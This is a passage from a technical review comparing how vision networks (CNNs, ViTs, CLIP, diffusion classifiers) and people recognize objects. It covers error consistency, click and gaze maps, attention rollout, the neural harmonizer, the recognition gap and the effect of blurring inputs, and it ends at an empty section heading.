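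Klein and colleagues later reanalysed the results with 10,000 bootstrap samples. People still scored higher than the models, but each model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The ranking's stability, measured by Kendall's τ (the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that change places), averaged 0.88, so about 94% of the pairs kept their order. The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly stable, although models with similar scores could easily change places.

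A narrow lead, such as ViT-Base's 0.015 over ResNet-50, is weak evidence on its own, but overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal. Models that classify the same images share much of their sampling error, as Athreya and Malladi point out, so testing the difference between them directly would be more sensitive than comparing their intervals. Klein and colleagues did not report such tests.

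Brain-Score uses the same human answers, but its ranking is less certain. Klein and colleagues found that a CLIP-trained ViT was first, but any of the top ten models could be second. They had to estimate this uncertainty from the published scores because the benchmark does not store the models' individual answers.

Unequal accuracy affects measured agreement even with better confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues showed that people in the 2021 experiments were usually closer in accuracy to one another than to the models. The maximum possible agreement was therefore usually higher between people than between people and models. Some of the higher agreement between people may come from this rather than from shared ways of recognizing objects.

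### Possible reasons for CLIP's lead

CLIP differed from the standard CNNs in its dataset, labels, objective and architecture, so Geirhos and colleagues examined these differences separately. They doubted that the number of images alone explained CLIP's lead, because Noisy Student had trained on a similar number and had a kappa of only 0.169. But another network had generated most of Noisy Student's labels, while CLIP learned from web captions. Noisy Student was also much more accurate than people, which limited its kappa.

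To test whether CLIP had benefited from better labels, the researchers used it to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on CLIP's top choices and another on the probabilities it gave to every category. Neither became much more accurate on the distorted images or agreed much more with people. Errors in ImageNet's labels are therefore an unlikely explanation for CLIP's results, although both networks were still trained only on ImageNet's images.

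The last test used a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 instead of a ViT. It did poorly on most of the distorted images, even though it was trained on the same 400 million images with the same objective. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CLIP's success depended on a combination of architecture and objective.

This is some of the strongest evidence that architecture matters, but ResNet-50 is older and smaller than the ViT. Vishniakov and colleagues later found that a ConvNeXt and a ViT of similar size had nearly equal shape bias after CLIP training. A modern CNN might therefore have done much better than ResNet-50 on error consistency too, but Geirhos and colleagues did not test one.

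### Why networks agree with one another

Networks with very different architectures often agreed more with one another than with people. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the networks learn the same shortcuts from the same training images. A flexible enough network will find whatever simple cues distinguish the categories, whether it uses convolution or attention. If this explanation is right, changing the training images should alter a network's errors more than changing its architecture.

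The researchers tested this by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks. VGG-16 and the small ViT had different architectures but were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Another ResNet-50 was trained on repainted ImageNet pictures. The BagNet could use only patterns within squares 9 pixels wide, so it could not learn many of the cues available to the others. The table gives each network's kappa with the standard ResNet-50.

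| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Repainted pictures | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small ViT | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

On sketches, ResNet-50's errors matched those of VGG-16 (0.74) and even the ViT (0.67) more closely than those of another ResNet-50 trained on different pictures (0.44). The same order held for repainted pictures, edge drawings and cue-conflict images. On silhouettes, though, the three scores were nearly equal (0.71, 0.68 and 0.67). The training pictures evidently affect errors more on some kinds of image than on others.

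Architecture still had some influence. ResNet-50 agreed less with the ViT than with VGG-16 on all five kinds of image, and the difference was large on edge drawings (0.41 with the ViT, 0.68 with VGG-16). This fits the expectation that CNNs tend to fail on the same images as other CNNs. But changing the training pictures had a much bigger effect on edge drawings, reducing agreement to 0.10.

Some of the lowest scores may again be due to unequal accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures should recognize other repainted pictures far better than a standard one, and the two networks could then agree little beyond chance. The BagNet's low score on silhouettes could have a similar cause, since a silhouette has few useful patterns within a 9-pixel square. The training pictures may have had so little effect on the silhouette scores because the two ResNet-50s were about equally accurate on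 silhouettes, but the published comparison gives only their kappas.

The second part of the shortcut explanation, that more flexible networks should agree more, also held on all five kinds of image. ResNet-50 agreed more with the ViT than with the BagNet, although the difference was only 0.04 on cue-conflict images.

Larger training sets could weaken these shared shortcuts. The two SWSL networks, which were trained on 940 million images, and CLIP were among the first models whose errors on sketches were more like people's errors than like those of standard models. The SWSL networks were CNNs, so this change did not require attention.

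### Results from 2025 and 2026

*LAION-C* (2025) uses new kinds of distorted images to test models trained on web-scale datasets. Their kappa with people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, so at least some of the models still differed greatly from people in which images they got wrong. Each image had only one human answer, so the benchmark cannot measure how well two people would agree on the same images.

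Athreya and Malladi used the silhouettes from the original shape and texture experiments, which several people had classified. The average kappa between two people was 0.489, which they used as the human-human ceiling. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, four reached this ceiling: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). All four are general-purpose models that can answer questions about images, and their developers do not disclose their size, so they provide little evidence about CNNs and ViTs.

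A model that scores above the ceiling is not necessarily more human-like than people are. Kappa between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The researchers compared each model with all ten people as a group. The most typical person scored 0.616 against the other nine, higher than any model.

Newer models do not necessarily make more human-like errors. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.431 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.589, but Opus 4.7 fell to 0.329 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.389. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since the test had only 80 images.

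The study also included 15 image encoders, some of which appear in the table.

| Model | Type | Training | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | ViT | labels | 76.2% | 0.218 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | labels | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | CNN | labels | 80.0% | 0.373 |
| Swin-Tiny | hybrid | labels | 80.0% | 0.373 |
| MAE | ViT | rebuilding hidden parts of images | 38.8% | 0.188 |
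| DINOv2 | ViT | self-supervised | 80.0% | 0.441 |
| SigLIP | ViT | image-text contrastive | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| CLIP | ViT | image-text contrastive | 75.0% | 0.453 |

The label-trained ViT matched people's errors less closely than either CNN or the hybrid, the opposite of what the 2021 regression would suggest. But Athreya and Malladi chose their encoders to vary the training objective, not the architecture, and these four networks differ in size and training recipe. With 80 images, the gap of about 0.10 between the ViT and ResNet-50 is also too small to settle which family is closer to people.

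The range among ViTs is wider, from 0.188 for MAE to 0.453 for CLIP. Differences in accuracy may have lowered MAE's score, but they don't explain the gap between CLIP and the label-trained ViT, because those two were almost equally accurate. The training objective is a likely cause, though the training images also differed.

These encoders could not name objects by themselves, so Athreya and Malladi used another 80 silhouettes to find each category's typical features, then assigned each test image to the category whose typical features were closest to its own. The scores therefore show what information the features contain and are not directly comparable with the 2021 scores, for which most networks used classifiers trained on photographs.

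The researchers also counted how often each model gave the most common human answer, even when that answer was wrong. ResNet-50 did so for 71.3% of the silhouettes and the label-trained ViT for 66.2%, although the ViT was slightly more accurate. The difference is only four images, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that a ResNet confused categories in a more human-like way than ViTs did.

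## Which parts of an image networks and people rely on

Two observers can both recognize a shovel, one by its blade and the other by the flower bed behind it. To detect such differences, researchers map how much each part of an image contributes to recognition, then compare the maps of networks and people. These comparisons have not shown CNNs or ViTs to be consistently closer to people, and changes in training have altered the maps more than changes in architecture have. The results also depend heavily on how researchers make the maps.

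### How researchers locate the evidence

Researchers can study what people rely on by asking them to mark it. In a game called Clicktionary, one player selects the parts of a photograph that seem most important for recognizing the object. A partner sees only those parts, on a blank canvas, and tries to name the object as quickly as possible. ClickMe has the same rules, except that the partner is a network, VGG-16. Averaging over many players gives a map of how likely people are to click each pixel. The map shows what people consider important, which may not be exactly what they use.

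A more direct test is to show people only part of a picture. If they can still name the object, the visible part is enough, although other parts might have worked as well. Eye tracking measures where people look, which may not be the part they use to recognize the object. People can recognize things at the edge of their vision, and they may look at a face out of interest even when they don't need it to tell that the picture shows a person.

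For networks, the simplest method uses gradients. If f is the network's score for a category and xⱼ is the value of pixel j, the importance of that pixel is

gⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ

which is how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. A slight change may have little effect on a network that is already certain, even if removing the whole object would change its answer. Occlusion tests larger changes by covering part of the picture and measuring how far the score falls, as Brendel and Bethge did with masked squares. But a picture with a hole in it is unlike the ones the network trained on. Grad-CAM, a common method for CNNs, works on a late layer instead of the pixels. It weights each filter's response map by how strongly the category score depends on that filter, then adds the maps into one coarse heat map.

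With ViTs, researchers can also use the attention weights, usually those that determine how much the class token takes from each patch. Attention rollout combines the weights from all layers. It averages them over the heads in each layer, which gives a matrix Ā, and adds the identity matrix I to allow for the skip connections. It then multiplies the layers together:

R = Âₗ ⋯ Â₂Â₁, where Â = (Ā + I) / 2

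Here l is the number of layers. The class token's row of R estimates how much each patch contributed to it.

An attention map does not by itself explain the network's answer. The attention weights determine how much of each patch's value vector the class token receives, but not what that vector contains or whether it raises or lowers the score for the chosen category. After the first layer, each patch's vector also carries information from other patches. The MLPs then transform the result, a step that rollout leaves out. *Through the Looking Glass*, which discusses eye tracking and language models, also cautions that attention is a computation inside a model, whereas gaze is a movement that depends on eyesight, muscle control and the viewer's task. Attention and gaze patterns can therefore look alike without sharing a mechanism.

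Even an accurate map shows only where the evidence is, but not what the network detects there. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability: Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models*, reports that such maps helped people spot simple biases in a network but helped little in more complex cases.

### Click maps for 84 networks

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used the two games to compare people with 84 networks. ClickMe had produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs, and the researchers tested the networks on those from ImageNet's validation set. They made the networks' maps from gradients because this works on any architecture without special settings.

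For each photograph, they ranked the pixels by importance in both maps and correlated the two rankings. People do not agree perfectly either. When the researchers repeatedly split the players into two halves, the maps from the two halves correlated at 0.66 on average. They therefore divided each network's average correlation, ρ, by this figure:

alignment = ρ / 0.66

A network would have an alignment score of 100% if it matched people as well as one half of the players matched the other. The best score was 38%, a correlation of only about 0.25, from an older CNN, DenseNet121. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network in the study, naming 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but it scored 22% on alignment. A BagNet limited to 33-pixel squares had the same alignment score, with an accuracy of 63%.

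People mostly clicked on parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings. The researchers also used the average of all the click maps as a prediction for every photograph. This average reflects the general tendency of objects to appear near the middle, but nothing about the individual picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks predicted people's clicks better than this average did.

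The ViT scored 28.7%, between the two CNNs, DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt, which were 16 points apart. Convolution alone therefore does not predict the score. The study's group of ten transformers is also too mixed for a clean comparison with CNNs, because it includes ConViT, which is a hybrid, and MLP-Mixer, which exchanges information between patches without attention.

Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. Shrinking the maps by a factor of 4 or 16 did not remove this pattern, so fine detail alone does not explain it. The pattern also appeared with the 200 Clicktionary photographs, which are a useful check because Clicktionary players had human partners, while ClickMe players may have learned to select whatever helped VGG-16. Fel and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks succeed partly by using shortcuts in ImageNet.

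The researchers then tested whether people and networks use the important parts in the same way. They showed 199 people the Clicktionary photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible against visual noise. Participants had 550 milliseconds to see each picture and decide whether it contained an animal. The networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more pixels became visible.

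More accurate networks again tended to be less like people. The 33-pixel BagNet matched people most closely, even though its ClickMe score was low. Across the ordinary networks, scores on this test correlated at 0.51 with ClickMe scores and at a statistically insignificant 0.21 with Clicktionary scores. A network can therefore have a fairly human-like map without using the marked parts as people do.

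### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues tried to close the gap by training networks on the click maps as well as the category labels. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the usual loss:

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + L_CE + λ₂ Σₖ θₖ²

The added term compares the network's gradient map, g, with the human click map, φ. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks both maps to the i-th of several sizes. Because click maps are not accurate to the pixel, comparing smaller versions rewards a network for relying on roughly the right area. The function z then rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the comparison depends on the pattern of importance, not its overall strength.

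The plus sign means negative values become 0. For example, if a map has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 becomes 3, while a pixel at 0.1 becomes −1 and then 0. So differences among unimportant pixels do not affect the loss. L_CE is the cross-entropy loss for naming the object, and the last term discourages large weights θ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

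The researchers trained three CNNs (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and EfficientNetB0) and a ViT this way on the whole ImageNet training set. They left out the added term for photographs that had no click map. The ViT's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 made similar gains. EfficientNetB0's alignment also rose sharply, but its accuracy hardly changed.

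The ViT gained 44 points, nearly three times the difference between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt, so changing the training made a larger difference than switching between these architectures. This is partly expected, because the harmonizer optimizes the same kind of map that the test measures. But the networks could not have reached such scores just by learning where people usually click. The average click map must have scored below 38%, since 42 networks beat it and the best of them scored 38%.

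The rapid animal test is stronger evidence because the harmonizer did not train networks on it. Harmonized networks resembled people more on this test too, especially the ViT. Fel and colleagues had expected less from the ViT because it lacks a CNN's built-in preference for local patterns, and they suggest that the method may suit flexible architectures particularly well.

The comparison was not perfectly matched, because the ordinary networks used weights released by other researchers while the harmonized ones followed a new training recipe. Fel and colleagues confirmed that the recipe without click maps gave the usual accuracy for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but they report no such check for the ViT. Some of the ViT's gain in accuracy could therefore come from the recipe rather than the click maps.

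### Human gaze and transformer attention

In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) kept the architecture and training images fixed and changed only the objective. They trained 36 small ViTs on ImageNet, half with labels and half with DINO, which trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. Each half had six networks with 4 layers, six with 8 and six with 12.

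They compared these networks with eye movements from 104 people who had watched a 77-second video of short scenes with human characters. The networks processed the video one frame at a time. For each attention head, the researchers took the peak of the class token's attention map as the equivalent of a gaze position. The distance between two observers i and j was

dᵢⱼ = medianₜ ‖ vᵢ(t) − vⱼ(t) ‖

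where v(t) is the gaze position at time t. From these distances they calculated how far each person and each head was from the typical human pattern.

The best heads of the 12-layer DINO networks were about as close to the typical pattern as adults without autism were (p = 0.10 for the difference). All other groups of networks were significantly further from it. Label-trained networks did worse than DINO networks in all nine comparisons, even when the label-trained network was deeper. For example, in a scene where people looked at one boy's face, the DINO heads' attention was also concentrated there, while the label-trained networks' attention was spread over faces, bodies and background.

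These results apply only to the five heads, out of 72 in a 12-layer network, whose attention was closest to human gaze. The researchers selected heads the same way in both kinds of network, so the comparison between objectives is fair, but most of a DINO network's attention is not like human gaze. Among 144 heads from the most human-like layers, 24 concentrated on faces, 92 covered whole figures and 28 covered the background. Even the face heads differed from people, as their attention peaked on faces 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults.

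The match held for dramas with human actors but was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films. Much of DINO's similarity to people may therefore come from a shared bias toward faces. But the face heads also picked out the odd item in artificial displays, such as a shape unlike the rest, so they did more than detect faces.

The researchers did not train CNNs with DINO, so the experiment cannot show whether attention was necessary for the result. They also tested two CNN-based models that other researchers had trained on human gaze, and both fell within the range of the adult viewers for all three kinds of film. Convolution evidently does not prevent a network from predicting where people look. The design of attention may still have some effect. Shi, Song and colleagues replaced self-attention with a recurrent mechanism that suppresses weaker signals, and report better maps on human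 eye-fixation data (*Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction*, 2022).

None of this shows that the attended patches drive the network's answer. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues came closer to testing that in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026). They took the attention map from a DINO network's last layer and had the network classify the picture from only the most attended square of 3×3 or 5×5 patches. They then added the next most attended square, and so on up to ten. As a control, they used randomly chosen squares.

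The network kept most of its accuracy with ten 3×3 squares, which cover at most 90 of the 196 patches, so DINO's attention seems to locate enough evidence to name the object. It also located more useful regions than models designed to predict human gaze did. But the classifier used features from the same DINO network, which may have given DINO's attention an advantage. The result suggests that the places people look at are not necessarily the most useful ones for a network.

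### Fine-tuning a transformer on human fixations

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a ViT directly on where people look. The data came from SALICON, in which people move a mouse over a blurred picture to show where they are looking, so it only approximates eye movements. Knights took a ViT-Base already trained to classify ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 10,000 pictures and tested it on another 5,000.

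The training changed only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the network's weights, and used two losses:

L = L_distill + λ L_KL

L_KL measures the difference between the network's attention rollout and the human fixation map. L_distill penalizes any change in the class token's final vector, which the network uses to classify the picture. Knights gave both equal weight (λ = 1).

A second ViT was trained the same way, except that each picture was paired with the fixation map of a different picture. This shuffled control could learn general habits, such as looking near the centre, but not which parts of a particular picture attract people. The ViT trained on the correct maps matched human fixations better than both the control and the original network on all five measures, and it improved on the original for every test picture.

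Knights also tested three tendencies that the training did not target directly. People look more at living things than at other objects, and more at small objects than at large ones, relative to their area. People's fixations are also concentrated, so maps of them have low entropy. A map spread evenly over an image of this size would have an entropy of 15.61 bits.

| Measure | People | Original ViT | Shuffled control | Tuned ViT |
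|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to living things minus other objects | +0.077 | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.029 |
| Attention to small objects minus large ones | +0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | +0.009 |
| Entropy of the map, in bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

The tuned ViT became slightly more like people on all three tendencies. It closed about a seventh of the gap for living things, and the shuffled control closed half as much. The preference for small objects is the most interesting result, because the original network had the opposite preference. But the tuned network learned from maps that contain these tendencies, so copying the maps would reproduce some of them.

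Tuning did not reduce accuracy. Knights compared the tuned and original networks using Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. These favoured equal accuracy by 222 to 1 on ImageNet, 243 to 1 on distorted ImageNet pictures and 89 to 1 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. But L_distill trained the network to keep its final vector the same, and the classifier that uses this vector did not change, so the training itself encouraged the network to give the same answers.

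The experiment therefore shows that a network's attention map can become more human-like while its answers hardly change. In contrast, Fel and colleagues found that the harmonizer greatly changed their ViT's gradient map and made its decisions more human-like, but hardly changed the correlation between its attention rollout and the click maps (0.393 without the harmonizer, 0.38 with it). Together, these results are strong evidence that attention maps and gradient maps measure different things, and that a human-like attention map is not enough to show that a network relies on human-like evidence.

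Knights applied a similar procedure to a ResNet-50, with much worse results. The network's correlation with human fixations fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights concludes that the ViT's separate attention layers make it uniquely suited to this kind of training. But for the ResNet, Knights used Grad-CAM instead of rollout, adjusted the last block of convolutional layers instead of attention layers, and gave the fixation loss a hundredth of the weight. The harmonizer had already improved the maps and accuracy of a ResNet-50, so the failure probably has more to do with the procedure than with convolution.

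### How the choice of map affects the result

Comparing a CNN's Grad-CAM map with a ViT's attention map mixes differences between the mapping methods with differences between the networks. The gradient map of the ViT tested by Fel and colleagues had an alignment of 28.7%, below DenseNet121's 38%. The same ViT's attention rollout had a correlation of 0.393. That would put the ViT level with DenseNet121 if the figure already allows for how much people agree with each other, or at about 60% if it does not. The choice of map could therefore reverse the ranking of the two networks.

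The maps also differ in resolution. A gradient map has a value for every pixel, while a ViT's attention map usually has 14×14 values and a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50's last stage has 7×7. Researchers enlarge and smooth the coarser maps before comparing them. Human maps are smooth too, so a coarse map may correlate with them better regardless of which parts of the image the network uses. A ViT's gradient map can also change abruptly at patch borders, because the network's first step processes each patch separately. Comparing all maps at several reduced sizes, as Fel and colleagues did, lessens these problems.

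Some bright spots in attention maps have little to do with the picture. They appear because, in many ViTs, a few patches develop vectors with unusually large values. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, found these artifacts in DeiT-III, CLIP and DINOv2, but not in a version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra vectors that do not correspond to any patch. A researcher who treats the brightest spot as equivalent to a person's gaze position could therefore be measuring an artifact.

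Artifacts may make label-trained ViTs look less human-like than they are. Walmer and colleagues found that in the later layers of ViTs trained with labels or captions, attention turned into sparse patterns that repeated across heads and had no apparent connection to the objects, even though the features kept improving. All six ViTs they studied could already separate objects from backgrounds by layers 3 to 6, so comparing only the last layer would miss much of what the label-trained networks had learned. Yamamoto and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the best heads from any layer, and DINO still did better.

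Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues report in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that the class token's attention in DINO's last layer often includes irrelevant areas and locates objects poorly. They attribute this to the training objective, which makes the class token summarize the whole image. They find more information about objects in the relations between patches.

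People tend to look near the centre of an image, which can make almost any map of predicted gaze seem human-like. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, tested six models that predict gaze, using webcam recordings of 2,993 US adults who viewed news pictures at home. The score was the probability that a model ranked a place someone had looked at above a randomly chosen place, so guessing would give 0.5. A map that just marked the centre scored 0.715, higher than the best model's 0.692.

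Sirotkina then took the comparison points from where people had looked in other pictures, which cancels out the general preference for the centre. The centre map fell to 0.502, about chance, and the four neural networks scored between 0.534 and 0.543. A map of where other people had looked in the same picture scored only 0.547, so the networks were close to the best possible score. Without the correction, the networks would have seemed worse than the centre map, which doesn't depend on the picture.

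The same problem could affect the results for DINO. Nozawa and colleagues found that DINOv2's heads concentrate near the centre, and Walmer and colleagues saw centred blobs in DINO's average maps. In Yamamoto and colleagues' videos, however, DINO heads matched people on faces to the left or right, which a preference for the centre would not explain. Knights did not use a centre-corrected score, but the shuffled control served a similar purpose.

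Human maps also depend on who takes part. Sirotkina found that different groups looked at much the same places but for different lengths of time. Museum visitors aged 75 and over, for instance, held fixations 23% longer than those aged 19 to 34. If a study weights each position by viewing time, as *Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation* does, the same network could match one group's map better than another's.

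### The recognition gap

How researchers choose the image parts they test can matter as much as how they draw the maps. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped photographs or reduced their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. A single small change often made recognition fall sharply. The recognition gap is the drop in recognition rate after such a change, so a fall from 90% to 20% is a gap of 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision models tested on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked.

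Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, pointed out that human responses had determined the crops. A network might depend just as sharply on different small details. They therefore searched for a network's own smallest recognizable crops, using the 33-pixel BagNet because it can process very small images. They started with the whole photograph and repeatedly tried smaller and blurrier versions, keeping the one the network recognized best. They stopped when the network gave the correct category a probability below 0.5 for every new version.

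On Ullman and colleagues' photographs, the BagNet's average gap was 0.99. For a pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step. The gap was this large even though Funke and colleagues defined it more strictly, comparing the last recognizable crop with the best of the smaller versions, whereas Ullman and colleagues used the worst. Matching the procedure removed the apparent difference between people and networks. In an earlier study, where a network determined the crops, the network's gap was fairly large and the human gap was small, the reverse of Ullman and colleagues' result.

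The BagNet's gap of 0.99 does not mean that it was more sensitive than people. Its gap is a drop in one network's probability, which can fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, while the human gap is an average over many people, who may stop recognizing the object at different points. Funke and colleagues also tested only one CNN. Their result still undermines the original conclusion, because both people and the network suddenly stopped recognizing objects when tested on crops suited to each.

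Fel and colleagues' rapid animal test has a similar weakness, because it revealed the pixels that Clicktionary players had chosen. A network that relied on other parts of the image would need more of the players' pixels to reach a given accuracy, even if it used those parts as efficiently as people use theirs. A fairer test would also reveal pixels in the order given by each network's own map.

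## How blur and input resolution change human-likeness

In these experiments, a network gets the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees the image briefly, through an eye that loses fine detail. When researchers removed some of this detail from the networks' input, shape bias rose by far more than the difference between CNNs and ViTs in matched comparisons, and error consistency with people also rose.

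### Fine detail and brief viewing

Researchers often measure spatial frequency in cycles per image, the number of times a pattern goes from light to dark and back across the picture. Each cycle needs at least two pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112 cycles. Shrinking it to 64 pixels removes everything above 32 cycles, and enlarging it afterward doesn't restore the lost detail. This is low-pass filtering, because it keeps only the lower frequencies.

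Gaussian blur does much the same thing more gradually. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and the width of the average is set by σ, measured in pixels. The blur multiplies the strength of a pattern with frequency f (in cycles per pixel) by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

On a 224-pixel image, a Gaussian blur with σ = 2.5 pixels preserves about half the contrast of a pattern with 17 cycles per image, and about 8% at 32 cycles.

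The human counterpart is the contrast sensitivity function. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a striped pattern, so someone who can just detect stripes with 1% contrast has a sensitivity of 100. The optics of the eye, the spacing of its light receptors and early processing in the visual system all reduce sensitivity to fine stripes. When people have plenty of time to look, they are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies. With brief flashes, the peak moves towards lower frequencies, and vision behaves more like a low-pass filter.

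In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues used to compare 52 models with people, each image covered 3 degrees of the visual field for 200 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it. The participants probably saw little of the finest detail, whereas the networks received all of it.

### Imagen's human-like scores

The importance of this difference became clear through a result that at first seemed to concern something else. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used text-to-image models to classify pictures. One of them was Imagen, a diffusion model from Google. The researchers added noise to a test picture and had Imagen remove it, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a cat". They repeated this for every category and chose the one whose reconstruction came closest to the original:

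answer = argmin_y E[ w(t) ‖x − x̂(xₜ, y)‖² ]

Here x is the picture, xₜ is the same picture with noise level t, and x̂ is the reconstruction for category y. The weight w(t) = exp(−7t) gives more influence to reconstructions from less noisy pictures.

Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, higher than the human average of 96%. Its error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest of any model at the time, compared with 0.26 for ViT-22B. Two other generative models, Stable Diffusion and Parti, had shape biases of 93% and 92%, but their error consistency was lower, at 0.26 and 0.23.

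Jaini and colleagues suspected that learning to remove noise had made the diffusion models rely on low frequencies. Imagen recognized blurred pictures as well as people did but had trouble with pictures that contained only high frequencies. Across 60 models, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy on blurred pictures was 0.59.

To test the effect of noise, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test pictures were noisy too. Noise in training raised error consistency slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24, but also adding it to the test pictures lowered error consistency to 0.18 and accuracy from 56% to 43%. Diffusion noise could therefore explain much of Imagen's shape bias, but it explained its human-like errors less convincingly. The researchers acknowledged that generative training, the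 data and the language model might also have contributed.

### Blurring the input of an unchanged network

Imagen normally produces a 64×64 image and then enlarges it with two more networks. Jaini and colleagues used only the first stage, so they had to shrink every test image to 64×64. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, by Wolff, Klein and colleagues, tests whether this shrinking alone could have produced the human-like scores.

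The researchers used OpenCLIP's ViT-H-14, a non-generative model, without changing its weights. They either shrank each test image to 64×64 pixels and enlarged it again, or blurred it. The table compares the results with those of people and two other models.

| Observer | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
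| ViT-H-14, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| ViT-H-14, images shrunk to 64×64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| ViT-H-14, images blurred (σ = 2.5) | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-H-14, learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |

Shrinking the images alone raised ViT-H-14's error consistency with humans above Imagen's and brought its shape bias most of the way to Imagen's. The best Gaussian blur raised error consistency further, halving the gap between Imagen and humans. As blur increased, shape bias kept rising, but error consistency peaked and then fell.

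The experiment shows that low resolution can produce scores like Imagen's without a generative objective. It does not rule out a contribution from the objective, because nobody could run the same Imagen model on larger images. Shrinking to 64×64 also cannot explain the high shape bias of Parti and Stable Diffusion, which received images 256 and 512 pixels wide. But those two models had no advantage over the unblurred ViT-H-14 on error consistency, so low resolution is a better explanation for Imagen's errors than for the shape bias of generative models in general. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, which varied only the objective within one CNN, also found that shape bias rose as training became more generative.

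Shape bias may rise because blur removes much of the texture from a cue-conflict image. If a network answers "cat" for a blurred image of a cat with elephant skin, it may do so because it can no longer detect the skin, not because it detects both cues and relies more on shape. The same could be true of people, who often failed to name the textures in Kim and colleagues' tests.

Wolff and colleagues also searched for the best possible filter by training how much of each frequency reached ViT-H-14, so that the model would be right and wrong on the same images as people. The learned filter kept mainly low frequencies. It had 12,544 adjustable values and fewer than 12,000 images to learn from, so the researchers added penalties to keep it smooth and sparse. They had no separate test images, so the filter's lead of 0.01 over simple blur is unconvincing.

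A filter based on human vision is better evidence, because nobody adjusted it to improve the scores. The researchers used a 1979 model of human vision to calculate the contrast sensitivity function for a 200-millisecond flash, then applied it to the images. Error consistency was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best Gaussian blur. The Gaussian that most resembled the human function also had a σ of about 2.5 pixels. One weakness is that contrast sensitivity describes the faintest stripes people can detect, and most of a photograph has much higher contrast.

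The effect appeared in several kinds of network. Wolff and colleagues blurred the input of ResNets, ViTs trained with labels, and several OpenCLIP models, including a ConvNeXt. Shape bias and error consistency rose in almost all of them. A ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with a blur of σ = 3, slightly more than Jaini and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached after retraining with noise.

The OpenCLIP models gained most from blur, and those with 14-pixel patches gained more than those with 32-pixel patches. Wolff and colleagues suggest that small patches make a transformer more likely to use fine texture, which blur then removes. But the models with 14-pixel patches were also larger, so patch size may not be the reason.

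Wolff and colleagues tested only brief viewing. With longer viewing, people make fewer mistakes, have time to move their eyes and can see finer detail, so networks might match them better with a different filter or none. The researchers also did not compare the filtered networks with brain recordings, because Brain-Score shrinks the test images by surrounding them with grey, which would interfere with the filter.

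### Accuracy and error consistency

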